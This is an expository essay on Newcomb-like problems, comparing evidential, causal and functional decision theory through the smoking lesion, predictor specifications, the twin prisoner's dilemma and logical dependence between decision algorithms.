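# Newcomb-like problems and logical dependence between decision algorithms

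## Newcomb's problem and the two standard ways to evaluate a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. In most everyday choices, whatever correlates with her act does so because the act causes it. In a Newcomb-like problem, her choice correlates with something that matters to her but that her act does not cause. Usually this is the behaviour of an accurate predictor, who forecast her choice and acted on the forecast before she chose. Philosophers have disagreed since 1969 about whether she should let such a correlation guide her. More recently, some decision theorists have answered that she should, provided that the prediction depends *logically* on her decision. This means that the prediction would differ if her way of deciding produced a different result, even though her act does not cause the prediction. They developed this proposal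 because they were dissatisfied with two older theories, evidential and causal decision theory, which give different answers to Newcomb's problem.

### The problem

An agent faces two boxes. She can see $1,000 in one of them. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already predicted her choice, and 99% of its past predictions of such choices were right. If it predicted one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box; if it predicted two-boxing, it left the box empty. The contents of the boxes can no longer change, and the agent knows all of this.

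| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The figures come from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which also uses dollars to stand for utility, the measure of how much the agent wants an outcome. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) recounts that he returned to it in 1974 and 1993. Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between two principles of choice that each seem harmless on their own.

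### Expected utility against dominance

One principle is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities the act might bring, each weighted by its probability. A ticket that pays $20 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $0 = $10.

The other principle is dominance. One act dominates another if it turns out better whatever state the world is in. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing in the table above, since it pays $1,000 more in each column. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice is better for the agent. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent knows this advice before she gets it, so it seems she can follow it without the friend.

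Dominance reasoning can mislead, as in the same chapter's example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she has no fun, and passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she doesn't study, she has fun, and passing is worth 5 and failing −2. Not studying therefore dominates, since it is better whether she passes or fails. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. The expected value of studying is therefore 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, while that of not studying is 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. Dominance reasoning fails here because passing and failing are not independent of what she does.

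So dominance needs states that are independent of the acts, but "independent" can mean two things. States are *causally* independent of an act if the act has no influence on them, and *probabilistically* independent if learning of the act would leave their probabilities unchanged. In the exam case, the states are independent in neither sense. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice, because learning that the agent one-boxes makes it far more likely that the box is full.

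One can also divide up the possibilities by whether the predictor got it right:

| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither act dominates. Whether the predictor is right is probabilistically independent of the choice, since the probability is 99% either way. But it depends causally on the choice. If the box is already full, taking the visible box as well makes the forecast wrong. Both tables describe the problem correctly. Decision theorists split into two camps over which kind of independence matters for choice, and therefore over which table the agent should reason from.

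### Evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the best expected outcome, conditional on the agent learning that she did it. This expectation uses conditional probabilities. P(B | A), read "the probability of B given A", is how likely B is supposing A is true. A can be evidence for B, and so raise its probability, without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next, even though the first toss has no effect on it.

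Writing U(o) for the utility of an outcome o and summing over all the outcomes an act a might have, the evidential expected utility of a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

For Newcomb's problem this gives:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An agent who follows EDT therefore one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000 for one-boxing in their passage on EDT, evidently a slip, since they later give $990,000 for the same sum.) The predictor need not be very accurate. If it has accuracy r on either choice, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when r × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000, which happens at any accuracy above 50.05%.

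The calculation above assumes that the agent assigns both acts a nonzero probability. Conditional probability is ordinarily undefined when the condition has probability zero, so an agent who is already certain that she will two-box cannot evaluate one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she then two-boxes, whatever the payoffs.

### Causal decision theory

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose expected causal consequences are best. Its defenders think she should evaluate each act by the counterfactual question of what would happen if she were to do it, rather than by the probability of each outcome conditional on her doing it.

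Fusco gives an example in which the two questions have different answers. A man does not know how wealthy he is. If he learns that he will buy a Rolex, he should think it more likely that he is rich, since rich people buy Rolexes. But if he *were* to buy one, he would have less money, so his being rich is less likely on the counterfactual supposition that he buys one.

Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972, proposed building this into expected utility directly: replace the probability of an outcome given the act with the probability that the outcome would happen if the agent performed the act. To prefer an act merely because it is evidence of something good is, he wrote, to change the evidence while knowing that one leaves the facts alone, and "only an ostrich" would see a reason in that. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the same idea in 1978. Their formula,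 as Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, presents it, comes to

EU(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) × U(o),

where "a □→ o" abbreviates "if I were to do a, o would happen".

In *Why Ain'cha Rich*, David Lewis sides with the two-boxers because he accepts the counterfactual "If I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". He sets aside "backtracking" counterfactuals, which reason from an act to what must have come before it. On a backtracking reading, if the chooser took only one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the box would be full. Much of the later argument about logical dependence concerns whether some reasoning that reaches this conclusion should be reconsidered.

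Causal graphs make the causal calculation mechanical. Each variable is a point, and arrows run from causes to effects. Suppose low air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. The graph has one arrow from pressure to the barometer and another from pressure to the storm. A low reading is normally evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make a storm more likely. Pushing the needle is an *intervention*, which means setting one variable to a value, cutting the arrows into it, and recomputing only what lies downstream. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(needle = low). Because the storm isn't downstream of the needle, the probability of a storm given do(needle = low) is the same as the probability of a storm.

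In the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition causes her act. It also causes the prediction, which settles the contents of the opaque box. The payoff depends on the act and the contents. With V for the utility she ends up with and E for its expected value, CDT selects the act a that makes

E(V | do(Act = a))

largest. Setting the act by hand cuts the arrow from predisposition to act. The payoff lies downstream, so the agent recomputes it. The contents of the opaque box do not, so the probability that it is full stays at some value q whichever act she considers:

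- One-boxing: q × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Under CDT, the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing for every q. At q = 0.01, the payoffs are $11,000 and $10,000; at q = 0.99, they are $991,000 and $990,000. An agent who follows CDT therefore two-boxes in both cases.

If she knows how she reasons, she also knows that the predictor very likely foresaw it, so she should not expect the million. Her q should be close to 0.01 and her expected winnings close to $11,000, the same value EDT assigns to two-boxing. Stalnaker readily accepts that someone who has taken both boxes should bet against having won the million. The camps disagree about whether she would have done better by taking one box.

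Two-boxers often present dominance as a separate argument on their side. I would be careful about counting it twice.

The table with "full" and "empty" columns favours two-boxing only if the agent holds the contents fixed while she varies her act, which is how CDT already imagines the alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares object more generally that every method of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance, so dominance is not a neutral way to choose between methods.

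### The smoking lesion

Two-boxers end up with less money in Newcomb's problem, which by itself might seem to settle the debate in favor of EDT. The usual case on the other side is medical. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* recounts that in the 1950s tobacco companies suggested that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a genetic disposition causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke. The story was false, but it raises the question of whether someone who believed it should stop smoking.

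In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer, which 1% of people without the lesion also get. Smoking itself has no effect on cancer. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

Gibbard and Harper's insight was that this is Newcomb's problem under other names:

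| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Predisposition to two-box | Lesion |
| Two-boxing, for an extra $1,000 | Smoking, worth $1,000 |
| Forecast of two-boxing | Cancer |
| Opaque box empty | Death |
| Opaque box full, worth $1,000,000 | Survival, worth $1,000,000 |

In the simplest model, the agent smokes if and only if she has the lesion, so the probabilities carry over unchanged. Under EDT, refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking is worth $11,000, so she refrains. Under CDT, her chance of survival is a fixed s whatever she does. Refraining is worth s × $1,000,000 and smoking is worth $1,000 more, so she smokes.

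Here the follower of EDT seems to be wasting money. She gives up $1,000 without changing her chance of survival, and gains only the absence of a bad sign. Lewis called this "managing the news." CDT faces a similar complaint in Newcomb's problem, where its followers predictably leave with about $1,000 while one-boxers leave with a million.

The two complaints are not equally strong, because the smoking lesion problem is a shaky refutation of EDT. Defenders of EDT reply that a smoker would notice her craving, and that smoking would then give her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion (the "tickle defence"). Yudkowsky and Soares, who also criticize EDT, call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers drop it. It requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires. Worse, nobody in a population of EDT followers would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with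 the lesion. The problem is still useful here because it closely matches Newcomb's problem.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Gibbard and Harper concluded from the match between the two problems that a rational agent cannot consistently both one-box and smoke. She must either two-box and smoke, as CDT recommends, or one-box and refrain, as EDT recommends. In each problem, a process that her act does not affect determines whether she gets the $1,000,000, and then she decides whether to take a sure $1,000. If the fact that her act does not affect this process is a reason to take the $1,000 in one problem, it should be a reason in the other. Causal decision theorists commonly argue that refraining from smoking is plainly irrational on the stated facts, so one-boxing is irrational too, and the predictor merely happens to reward it.

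Over many rounds of both problems, the agent who does best on average is the one who one-boxes and smokes. She gets the million that two-boxers rarely get, and she keeps the $1,000 that abstainers give up without gaining anything. Defending that combination as more than a convenient mixture of two theories requires explaining why she should consider her choice's correlation with a forecast but not its correlation with a disease. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the reason is that a predictor models her decision and a lesion does not. The defense then depends on whether that difference is principled.

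## How to specify a problem with an accurate predictor

Whether a predictor differs in principle from a lesion depends on how the predictor works, but the usual telling of Newcomb's problem gives only its success rate. From that rate alone, an agent cannot tell whether the predictor studied her reasoning or merely noticed that people of her age and schooling tend to take both boxes. She also cannot tell whether the rate holds for people like her. Some of the long disagreement about the problem may exist because people are picturing different problems.

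### What the description must fix

The statistician Radford Neal (2026) lists thirteen requirements in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, most of them details of the scenario. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It fills the boxes before the agent starts deliberating, and she then has plenty of time to think and may change her mind. She wants only the money from this one round.

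Two of the thirteen matter more, because without them the accuracy figure is useless to her. The predictor must be right equally often about people who one-box and people who two-box. Otherwise a predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everybody would count as 95% accurate in a population where 95% two-box, though it would be wrong about every one-boxer. And the agent must be able to apply the figure to herself. If R is the accuracy and B stands for everything she knows, including how her deliberation has gone so far, then

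P(forecast correct | one-box and B) = P(forecast correct | two-box and B) = R.

Private knowledge easily breaks this condition. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) in which a game-show oracle that is right 99% of the time asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. She then learns nothing new about the contents from her choice, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. The story isn't a case of Newcomb's problem, though Neal reads it as mockery of two-boxers.

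Neal compares his list with two from 2018. According to Neal, the decision theorist James Joyce gives five conditions. Two require the predictor to examine the agent's brain state, which Neal considers too narrow and insufficient for reliable prediction. The other three match conditions on Neal's list: the boxes' contents are fixed once the prediction is made, the predictor is reliable whichever act the agent chooses (and nothing she knows about herself undermines that), and she remains free to reconsider. José Luis Bermúdez's conditions cover Newcomb-like problems in general. He stresses that EDT and CDT must give conflicting advice, since a case where they agree cannot help anyone decide between them. He also doubts that any real situation proposed so far qualifies, and challenges his opponents to describe one fully and explain how a rational agent could acquire the conditional probabilities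 it requires. Neal offers his paper as an answer to that challenge.

A description should also say whether the agent may leave her choice to chance. Nozick discouraged this by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds the stipulation arbitrary, but dropping it makes the predictor's accuracy harder to specify. Suppose half the population one-boxes with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the halves apart. If it forecasts each person's more likely choice, it will be right 80% of the time. But an agent who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the box is full. The forecast is then certain to be right if her random device selects one box and wrong if it selects two. Neal therefore requires only that, before the device produces a result, she expect the forecast to be correct with probability R.

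### How accurate the predictor has to be

At these payoffs, as the earlier calculation showed, EDT recommends one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%. More generally, with M for the million and K for the thousand, it does so when

R × M > K + (1 − R) × M, that is, when R > ½ × (1 + K/M).

The threshold is so close to 50% because the million is so large relative to the $1,000. At 50.05%, the opaque box is only 0.1 percentage points more likely to be full if she one-boxes than if she two-boxes, but 0.1% of a million dollars is $1,000, the amount she gives up by one-boxing. If the opaque box could hold only ten times the visible sum, the threshold would be 55%.

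CDT recommends two-boxing at every accuracy, so the theories conflict as soon as R passes the threshold, even if the predictor is far from perfect. Nozick, however, called it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes at 60% accuracy. Neal expects that many people would still take one. He reviews an experiment in which Shafir and Tversky (1992) told 40 participants that a program had forecast one-boxers correctly 92% of the time and two-boxers 83% of the time, and 65% took one box. This is weak evidence about how people would choose with a million dollars at stake, because the program did not exist and the stakes were around a dollar.

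High accuracy makes the story easier to believe. An agent who is told that the predictor is 90% accurate may suspect that she is among the 10% it gets wrong. She has less reason to suspect this if the accuracy is 99.99%.

### Forecasts from a person's traits

Neal describes how an unscrupulous experimenter with plenty of money could build a moderately accurate predictor today. The experimenter sorts people into categories by traits such as birthplace, height and whether they have studied philosophy, then measures what share of each category one-boxes. Asking people what they would do is unreliable, so he has to convince a sample of them, with bribed witnesses if necessary, that they face a real predictor of some stated accuracy, and watch what they choose. If the data don't support the accuracy he claimed, he claims a lower one to a fresh sample, and repeats this until the predictor's accuracy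 matches his claim.

In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% one-box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To make these rates equal, it always forecasts one-boxing for the smaller category and forecasts it with probability 0.139 for the larger one. It then correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

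Whether a participant faces Newcomb's problem still depends on what she knows. If she knows her category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast. If she has no idea which category she is in, and no other relevant information about herself, the predictor's overall accuracy applies to her exactly. In intermediate cases, the probability she should give to the forecast being correct varies. For a predictor with 70% accuracy, Neal calculates that someone in a category that makes up a fifth of the population should, on one set of prior opinions, put this probability at about 63%. On a more lopsided set, she should put it at only 29% once she has two-boxed.

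Neal thinks a participant who does meet the conditions should take both boxes. He argues for this by degrees, starting from the smoking lesion. First he supposes that the lesion affects which decision rule people use rather than how much they want to smoke, so that no craving gives it away. Then he introduces an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody: it fills every opaque box if most of the population one-boxes, and none otherwise. Participants know the size of the majority, R, but not which way it leans. Someone who finds both directions equally likely and regards herself as typical should conclude, if she one-boxes, that the box is full with probability

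0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R.

An agent who follows EDT one-boxes in this case. But everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. The objection that two-boxers end up poorer therefore doesn't apply here.

Neal extends this verdict to individual forecasts by pointing to the common causes (genes, upbringing, books) that must link her choice to the choices of the people in the data. If she knew exactly how they did so, she would take both boxes whatever the details were, so she should take both without knowing them. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT and whom Neal quotes, replies to arguments of this form that her act is a sign of what is in the box before she learns the details, but not afterwards. These are different problems, and assuming that the difference cannot matter begs the question against EDT. This seems logically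 right, but it leaves followers of EDT in an odd position. In the version where the lesion affects decision rules, they would apparently pay to find out whether they have it, and then smoke whatever the answer.

### Forecasts from a model or a copy

Suppose the agent thinks of a new argument while deliberating, and it changes her mind. A prediction based on her traits reflects the argument only to the extent that people like her tend to be moved by such arguments. A good model of her reasoning would reproduce the argument itself. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind the second kind of predictor, which builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about what she will do.

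Neal argues that predicting a person's choice with about 99.99% accuracy would require a detailed simulation of their thoughts and surroundings, since the choice can depend on whether they remember something or their pencil lead breaks. He doesn't give the accuracy above which predictions based on a person's traits no longer suffice, so it is unclear whether a predictor with the customary 99% accuracy would need a simulation or only knowledge of those traits.

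If such a simulation is conscious, the agent cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Neal accepts the functionalist view of the mind, on which it would be conscious because it does everything her brain does. On that assumption, even CDT recommends one-boxing. If she is the original, one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the original's box. At even odds, the expected gain is

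½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

This result holds only if the simulation cares what the original receives. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation not to care, but under CDT, an agent who cares only about what happens to herself should still take both boxes. The result also fails if the simulation is not conscious, in which case Neal would treat it like a forecast based on the agent's traits.

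Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations of the agent and goes with the majority. The agent does best to randomise, one-boxing with probability 0.99983, which has an expected payoff eight cents higher than certain one-boxing. Although the gain is trivial, Neal takes it to refute the idea that the original and her simulations are one person who necessarily makes one choice.

Computer programs are easier to predict than people. Anyone can copy a program's state exactly, run the copy on a faster machine in the same artificial environment, and learn its choice in advance. Neal sets such agents aside because his question is how humans should choose. But he also finds it hard to say whether any predictor falls between the trait-based kind and the conscious simulation, accurate enough to track the chooser's reasoning without itself being a mind. A program that reads another short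 program and works out what it must return seems to be such a predictor. Programs can even search for proofs about each other. This kind of predictor can be perfectly accurate, and few people would be tempted to think it simulates anybody.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a twin

The predictor can also be another person in the same situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives each prisoner the chance to take a visible $1,000. Whoever leaves it gets nothing for doing so, but the partner then receives $1,000,000. One prisoner's payoffs are:

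| | Partner leaves the $1,000 | Partner takes it |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves it | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes it | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the same four payoffs, in the same positions, as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis argues that the two problems are alike in more than their payoffs. In both, an agent can take a thousand and may also get a million, and her act does not influence whether she gets the million. In Newcomb's problem, she gets the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave the thousand. The prediction can come after her choice, so long as she cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome *could* support one. One good process of that kind is to put a replica of her in her position and see what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer,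 or the other prisoner.

The partner may be a poor replica, so Lewis works out how good it has to be. Let a be the probability that the partner leaves the money given that she does, and b the probability that the partner takes it given that she does. Under EDT, leaving the money is worth a × $1,000,000, and taking it is worth $1,000 + (1 − b) × $1,000,000. Leaving it is better when a + b > 1.001, that is, when the average of a and b exceeds 0.5005. This is the earlier threshold without the requirement of equal accuracy. Dropping that requirement allows some strange cases, such as Neal's example of a = 0.2 and b = 0.9. The average is 0.55, so EDT recommends giving up a sure $1,000 even though the million will be missing four times out of five.

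The psychological twin, a case Nozick had already described, is at the other extreme. The partner thinks so much like the agent that the agent can be practically certain they will choose alike. Many people feel that the agent should cooperate with her twin, even if they themselves would two-box in Newcomb's problem. If Lewis is right, those two positions are inconsistent. Lewis himself takes the thousand in both problems, "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", because the agent's choice does not affect her partner's. Leslie (1991) thinks that Lewis does not follow his own points to their conclusion. Leslie imagines that he has an exact double in another half of the universe. To have a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone at the corresponding bird here. He calls this "quasi-causing" the other bird's death, and holds that quasi-causing is as good as causing for guaranteeing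 that things get done.

Bermúdez has disputed Lewis's claim that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are equivalent, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends Lewis against him. According to Neal, the 2018 version of Bermúdez's objection is that a player in a prisoner's dilemma by definition has no knowledge of the other's choice, whereas Newcomb's problem requires her act to be evidence about the prediction. Neal dismisses this as a dispute about words, and the objection indeed doesn't address what someone facing Lewis's payoffs should do.

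Neal classes the prisoner's dilemma with the impersonal problem and recommends defecting, because one embezzler's choice is equally good evidence about any other embezzler of the same type. If a population pairs off at random, its cooperators end up $1,000 worse off on average than its defectors. This argument is weaker when the partner is a twin, because twins are not paired at random. Neal allows that cooperators could come out ahead if people met only partners from their own group and some groups were more cooperative than others. He would still defect because, he argues, people don't choose their group.

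Neal treats voting in a large election in the same way. A purely selfish citizen who takes her own vote as a sign that like-minded people are voting is reasoning as EDT recommends, and he thinks she should stay at home. His counterexample is a conscientious liberal in an electorate where most conscientious people are conservative. Her voting would be a sign of high conservative turnout, so EDT would tell her not to vote.

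Lewis's equivalence between Newcomb's problem and the prisoners' dilemma also shows why a problem description must specify whether the agent will play again. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, uses standard game-theoretic results to conclude that the agent should one-box if the problem repeats indefinitely and two-box if it occurs once.

### When the description contradicts the agent

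A problem can specify everything above and still be impossible for some agents. Nate Soares gives an example in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, a 2017 exchange with an anonymous acquaintance. An agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check. The problem also specifies that she knows she will take the $100 if and only if a ray hits her.

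A follower of EDT reasons that taking the $100 would mean she had been hit, for a net loss of $900. She takes the $1, and the description is true of her. A follower of CDT sees that her choice doesn't affect cosmic rays and takes the $100 without having been hit, so the description is false of her. It is also false of an agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal to choose the output of one's decision algorithm that would be best, given everything that depends on that output. Soares concludes that the consistency of a problem statement can depend on the agent's algorithm. He considers it an advantage for an algorithm to make descriptions of bad outcomes inconsistent.

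For some agents, an accurate predictor cannot exist. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and an agent one-boxes when she sees an empty box and two-boxes when she sees a full one. Every forecast about her will be wrong. Neal finds a subtler case in Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance" problem. The opaque box holds $100 or nothing, the transparent box is empty, and after choosing, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. If she uses CDT to plan both moves in advance, she is left with two plans. One-boxing and betting against the predictor pays $75 for certain. Two-boxing with the same bet pays $175 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and loses $25 if it forecast two-boxing. Leaning towards one box makes her more confident that the predictor forecast one-boxing, which favours the two-box plan. Leaning towards two boxes has the reverse effect. Neal argues that her final choice will be effectively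 random, so a predictor relying on traits could not be accurate about her. If the predictor uses near-perfect simulation, he thinks both CDT and evidential decision theory recommend taking one box and betting that the forecast was right.

It is therefore safer to stipulate how the predictor makes its forecasts and work out its accuracy for a given agent than to stipulate an accuracy and assume it holds for every agent.

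### Is the difficulty only one of formalisation?

Soares's acquaintance, who seems to be a game theorist, thought such puzzles showed that people don't know how to formalise problems with very good predictors, not that anyone's decision theory is wrong. On this view, FDT shows how to formalise them by letting the agent choose between possible outputs of her algorithm instead of between acts. The standard tools of game theory and causal modelling will then find the right answer. The acquaintance also suspected that many problems with perfect predictors are inconsistent, because game theorists normally assume that agents have correct expectations, including about themselves. In Death in Damascus, for example, Death is certain to be waiting in whichever city the agent picks, so a follower of CDT cannot both have correct expectations and respond best to them.

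Soares replied that "best response" there already means best by CDT's way of imagining the alternatives, which is the point in dispute. All decision problems for a deterministic agent involve impossibilities, because she will take only one of her options and the others she weighs cannot happen. The question is which impossibilities to imagine. The predictor also doesn't need to be perfect. Soares says that a blackmail puzzle the two discussed works with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and probably with one who is right 51% of the time if the costs differ enough. His main evidence that more than formalisation is at stake is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where standard game theory recommends defecting but two agents who know that they both follow FDT will cooperate.

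Lewis's position supports Soares on this, though Lewis would have rejected FDT's advice. He allows that the partners may be certain to decide alike. His description is not vague, and he still takes the thousand, so more detail about the twin would not change his mind. He would object to letting the agent choose her algorithm's output, a step the correspondent regards as notation, because it assumes that the partner's act, or the forecast, varies with that output. This assumption is plausible when the predictor runs a copy of her program, but much less so when the predictor goes by her height and birthplace. Neal sees two ways for a defender of FDT to handle the latter case. The defender can two-box and give up the claim that FDT makes its followers rich where CDT fails. Or she can suppose that if she chose differently, the earlier participants whose choices make up the data would have chosen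 differently too, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

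## How to tell whether a prediction depends on the decision

The argument for logical dependence is about predictors that work through the agent's own reasoning, not those that go by her height or birthplace:

1. The agent's choice is the output of a decision algorithm, which takes her beliefs, goals and observations as its input.
2. An accurate predictor computes that algorithm on the same input, or works out from a model of her what it returns.
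3. An algorithm cannot give two different outputs on one input.
4. So anyone who supposes that the agent chooses differently must also suppose that the predictor predicts differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend each of these steps, though not as a numbered argument. If the conclusion is true, the agent in Newcomb's problem should compare one-boxing with the box very probably full to two-boxing with the box very probably empty, so she should one-box.

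### Two calculators

Suppose two people on opposite sides of the globe each enter 6288 + 1048 into a calculator. The calculators exchange no signals and may have different designs, but someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. Here, both displays depend on the sum, and neither depends on the other. In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's model of her are like the two calculators, whether that model is a computer simulation, a mental picture or notes on scratch paper.

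Subjunctive dependence also covers ordinary causation. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, her writing depends on the display, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. A coincidental match does not count as subjunctive dependence. If her calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

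In each case, the question is whether one thing would have been different if another had been. This is easy to answer for the colours, since there could have been a green calculator in Paris. It is harder for the sum, because 6288 + 1048 could not have had a different answer.

### Is the choice the output of an algorithm?

One objection to the first premise is that it reverses the order of explanation. A calculator displays 7336 because of its circuits, and the addition function has no effect on them. People call the device an adder because of what it displays, or would display, for various inputs. Similarly, a brain moves a hand, and a function only describes what the brain does. On this view, if the agent had taken two boxes, a different function would have described her brain, and nothing would follow about the forecast.

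Yudkowsky and Soares can accept most of this. They take no position on whether functions exist as objects, and they deny that any signal travels from the act to the forecast. Only the last step threatens the argument. It replaces the question "What if my algorithm returned something else?" with "What if I had a different algorithm?"

They consider this replacement themselves, as a way to avoid supposing something impossible, and find that it doesn't help. Suppose the agent's actual function is *d*, and she imagines running another function, *f*. The predictor modelled *d*, so if she leaves the forecast alone, she is imagining a predictor who modelled the wrong function. To keep the predictor accurate, she has to imagine it predicting as if *d* behaved like *f*, which is the same impossible supposition. She could also imagine that she had *f* before the predictor examined her. The forecast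 would then change through ordinary causation, but she would be supposing a different past as well as a different choice.

The premise is almost trivial for a computer program, since a programmer wrote the function down before any machine ran it. It is an idealisation for a person, because nobody wrote her function down and it is disputable whether there is a fact about which algorithm a brain runs. Her choice may also depend partly on chance events in her brain, which no function of her beliefs and goals would include.

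### Which predictors compute the algorithm?

William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that most predictors would not satisfy the second premise. A predictor might know only where the agent comes from, and rely on a tendency of Scots to one-box and the English to two-box. It might know how she has acted before. Or it might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. None of these predictors runs anything like her algorithm, so on the most natural reading, FDT treats the match between prediction and choice as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the theory's motivation, because the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

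The argument does have this narrower scope, but that weakens it less than he suggests. If the predictor goes only by nationality, every Scot finds the same thing in the opaque box. Two-boxers then end up no poorer than one-boxers who received the same forecast, as in Neal's impersonal problem.

The predictor who knows her past behaviour is harder to classify. If she faced the same problem last year with the same beliefs and goals, her choice then was an output of the same algorithm on nearly the same input. That choice is good evidence of what she will do now, just as an old result from one calculator is good evidence of what another will display for the same calculation. A record of what she did in unrelated situations is more like information about her nationality.

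A predictor can also compute the algorithm but still make mistakes. A cosmic ray might strike a calculator's circuits, or an observer might misread the display. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such errors, or chance in the agent's own behaviour, weaken the dependence without eliminating it.

An accuracy figure does not measure how strong the dependence is. Suppose that the predictor correctly computes the agent's algorithm with probability c, and otherwise forecasts one-boxing with a fixed probability g, whatever the algorithm returns. The opaque box is then full with probability

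- c + (1 − c) × g if her algorithm returns "one-box";
- (1 − c) × g if it returns "two-box".

The difference is c. At the standard payoffs, one-boxing is better if c × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, that is, if c exceeds 0.001. When g is one half, that threshold corresponds to an accuracy of 50.05%, which is where EDT starts to recommend one-boxing. But a predictor that uses only nationality has c = 0 even if it is right 99% of the time.

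### The precommitment test

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a way for even a causal decision theorist to tell predictors from lesions, by considering which binding commitments she would accept. She would eagerly accept a commitment to one-box that takes effect before the predictor makes its forecast, but she would refuse a commitment not to smoke, even one that takes effect before any cancer spreads.

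On the figures used so far, she expects about $11,000 from Newcomb's problem if she makes no commitment and $990,000 if she binds herself, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the commitment. A commitment not to smoke would deprive her of a pleasure worth $1,000 and leave her chance of cancer unchanged, so she should refuse it even if it is free. The two problems have the same payoffs and probabilities, but they differ importantly by CDT's own standards.

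This weakens the claim that anyone who smokes must also two-box, but it doesn't refute CDT. The commitment comes before the forecast and causes it, while the choice comes afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Simon Burgess as a causal decision theorist who accepts that an agent should bind herself if she gets the chance and two-box if she doesn't.

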